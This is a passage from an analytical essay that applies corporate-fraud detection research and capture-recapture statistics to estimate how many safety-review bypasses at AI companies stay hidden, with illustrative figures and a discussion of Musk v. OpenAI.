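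The results for auditors are relevant to the auditing firms that AI companies have agreed to hire. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud came out in some other way. But after a new standard in 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, their share of detections rose from 6 to 24 percent. The Enron scandal probably also made them more careful, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. Still, how often AI auditors expose bypasses could depend heavily on what the rules require of them.

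### How much fraud nobody finds

A study of exposed frauds can't count the hidden ones. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how many frauds stay hidden by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large US public companies were Andersen's clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal, they had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers examined them much more closely.

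The method compares these companies with the clients of other auditors. It includes only frauds that began before the scandal, so the extra scrutiny can't have deterred them. It also assumes that fraud had been equally common in both groups. Earlier research supported this assumption, since Andersen's clients had not needed to correct their accounts more often than similar companies.

Suppose frauds came to light at 1 percent of ordinary companies and 3 percent of former Andersen clients. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, the true rate was 3 percent in both groups, and normal scrutiny caught one in three. If it exposed only 80 percent, the true rate was 3.75 percent, and normal scrutiny caught about 27 percent. Dividing the first group's rate by the second's therefore gives an upper limit on the share of frauds that normally gets caught.

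With real data, the ratio ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on the measure of misconduct. The best estimate was 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. So for every fraud that came to light, about two stayed hidden. Dyck and colleagues also estimated that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They use "fraud" loosely, because the companies settled the cases and no court established intent to deceive.

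The public probably hears of a smaller share of AI safety bypasses than of securities frauds, so the two-thirds estimate for hidden frauds is likely too low for bypasses. Securities fraud is illegal and often costs investors money when it comes out. Public companies must have their accounts audited, and short sellers can profit from finding a problem. A bypassed safety review may be legal, harm nobody and leave no trace in the accounts that auditors check.

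On balance, one third looks more like an optimistic guess than a cautious one, though there are some reasons for optimism. The leading AI companies get a huge amount of press attention, and many of their staff joined because they worry about AI risk, so they may speak up where an accountant would not.

Musk v. OpenAI put one company under intense scrutiny and turned up few new bypasses. This is only weak evidence that few remained hidden, because safety reviews were a side issue in the case and the lawyers weren't searching for bypasses thoroughly.

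### Estimating the hidden cases from two lists

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, is another way to estimate how many cases nobody has recorded. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, explain how it works for killings. Two groups compile separate lists, and an analyst checks how many cases appear on both. If the lists overlap a lot, probably few cases are missing from both.

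For bypasses, call the unknown total N. One channel finds n1 cases, a second finds n2, and m of these are the same. The first channel has found a share n1/N of all cases. If the channels work independently and every case is equally easy to find, the first should also have found about that share of the second channel's cases, so m/n2 is about n1/N. Rearranging gives:

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose reporters find 12 bypasses and lawyers find 10, with 3 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 3 = 40. Together they have found 19 different bypasses, so about 21 remain hidden. These figures are invented because nobody has good enough lists to make this estimate for real AI companies.

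Now suppose the true total is still 40, but the lawyers get some of their cases from newspapers. They again find 10, but the reporters already had 6 of them. The estimate falls to 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two channels have found 16 different cases, so the formula gives only 4 hidden cases, when there are really 24. The search looks nearly complete because the lawyers copied cases from the reporters, even though it was less thorough than before.

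Assuming that lists are independent can seriously understate the number of hidden cases. Lum and Ball examined an official US estimate of 7,427 killings by police in the years 2003 to 2009 and 2011, including 2,103 missing from both of the lists it was based on. The estimate assumed that the two lists were independent, but 26 states found cases for one list only through the news media, and a killing that made the news was probably more likely to reach the other list too. Lum and Ball measured how strongly similar lists overlapped in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria. When they assumed a similar link between the American lists, the estimate rose to about 10,000, with roughly half of the killings on neither list.

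The method can also greatly overestimate the total. If directors mainly hear about misreported approvals and junior staff mainly see rushed tests, their lists will overlap very little, even if each includes nearly every case of its kind. Chance also matters a lot when there are only a handful of cases, because an overlap of one case instead of two doubles the estimate.

For AI companies, copying is probably the bigger problem. Tasha McCauley's deposition in Musk v. OpenAI covered three incidents involving the DSB, all of which the press had already reported. If the deposition is the second list, m equals n2 and the formula gives N = n1, which would mean that no bypasses remain hidden beyond those in the press. But Musk's lawyers were working partly from press reports, so the two lists aren't independent and the estimate isn't reassuring.

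A third list would help an analyst measure how much the other two depend on each other. It wouldn't help with a bypass that had no chance of appearing on any list, such as an oral decision that both people involved have strong reasons to forget.
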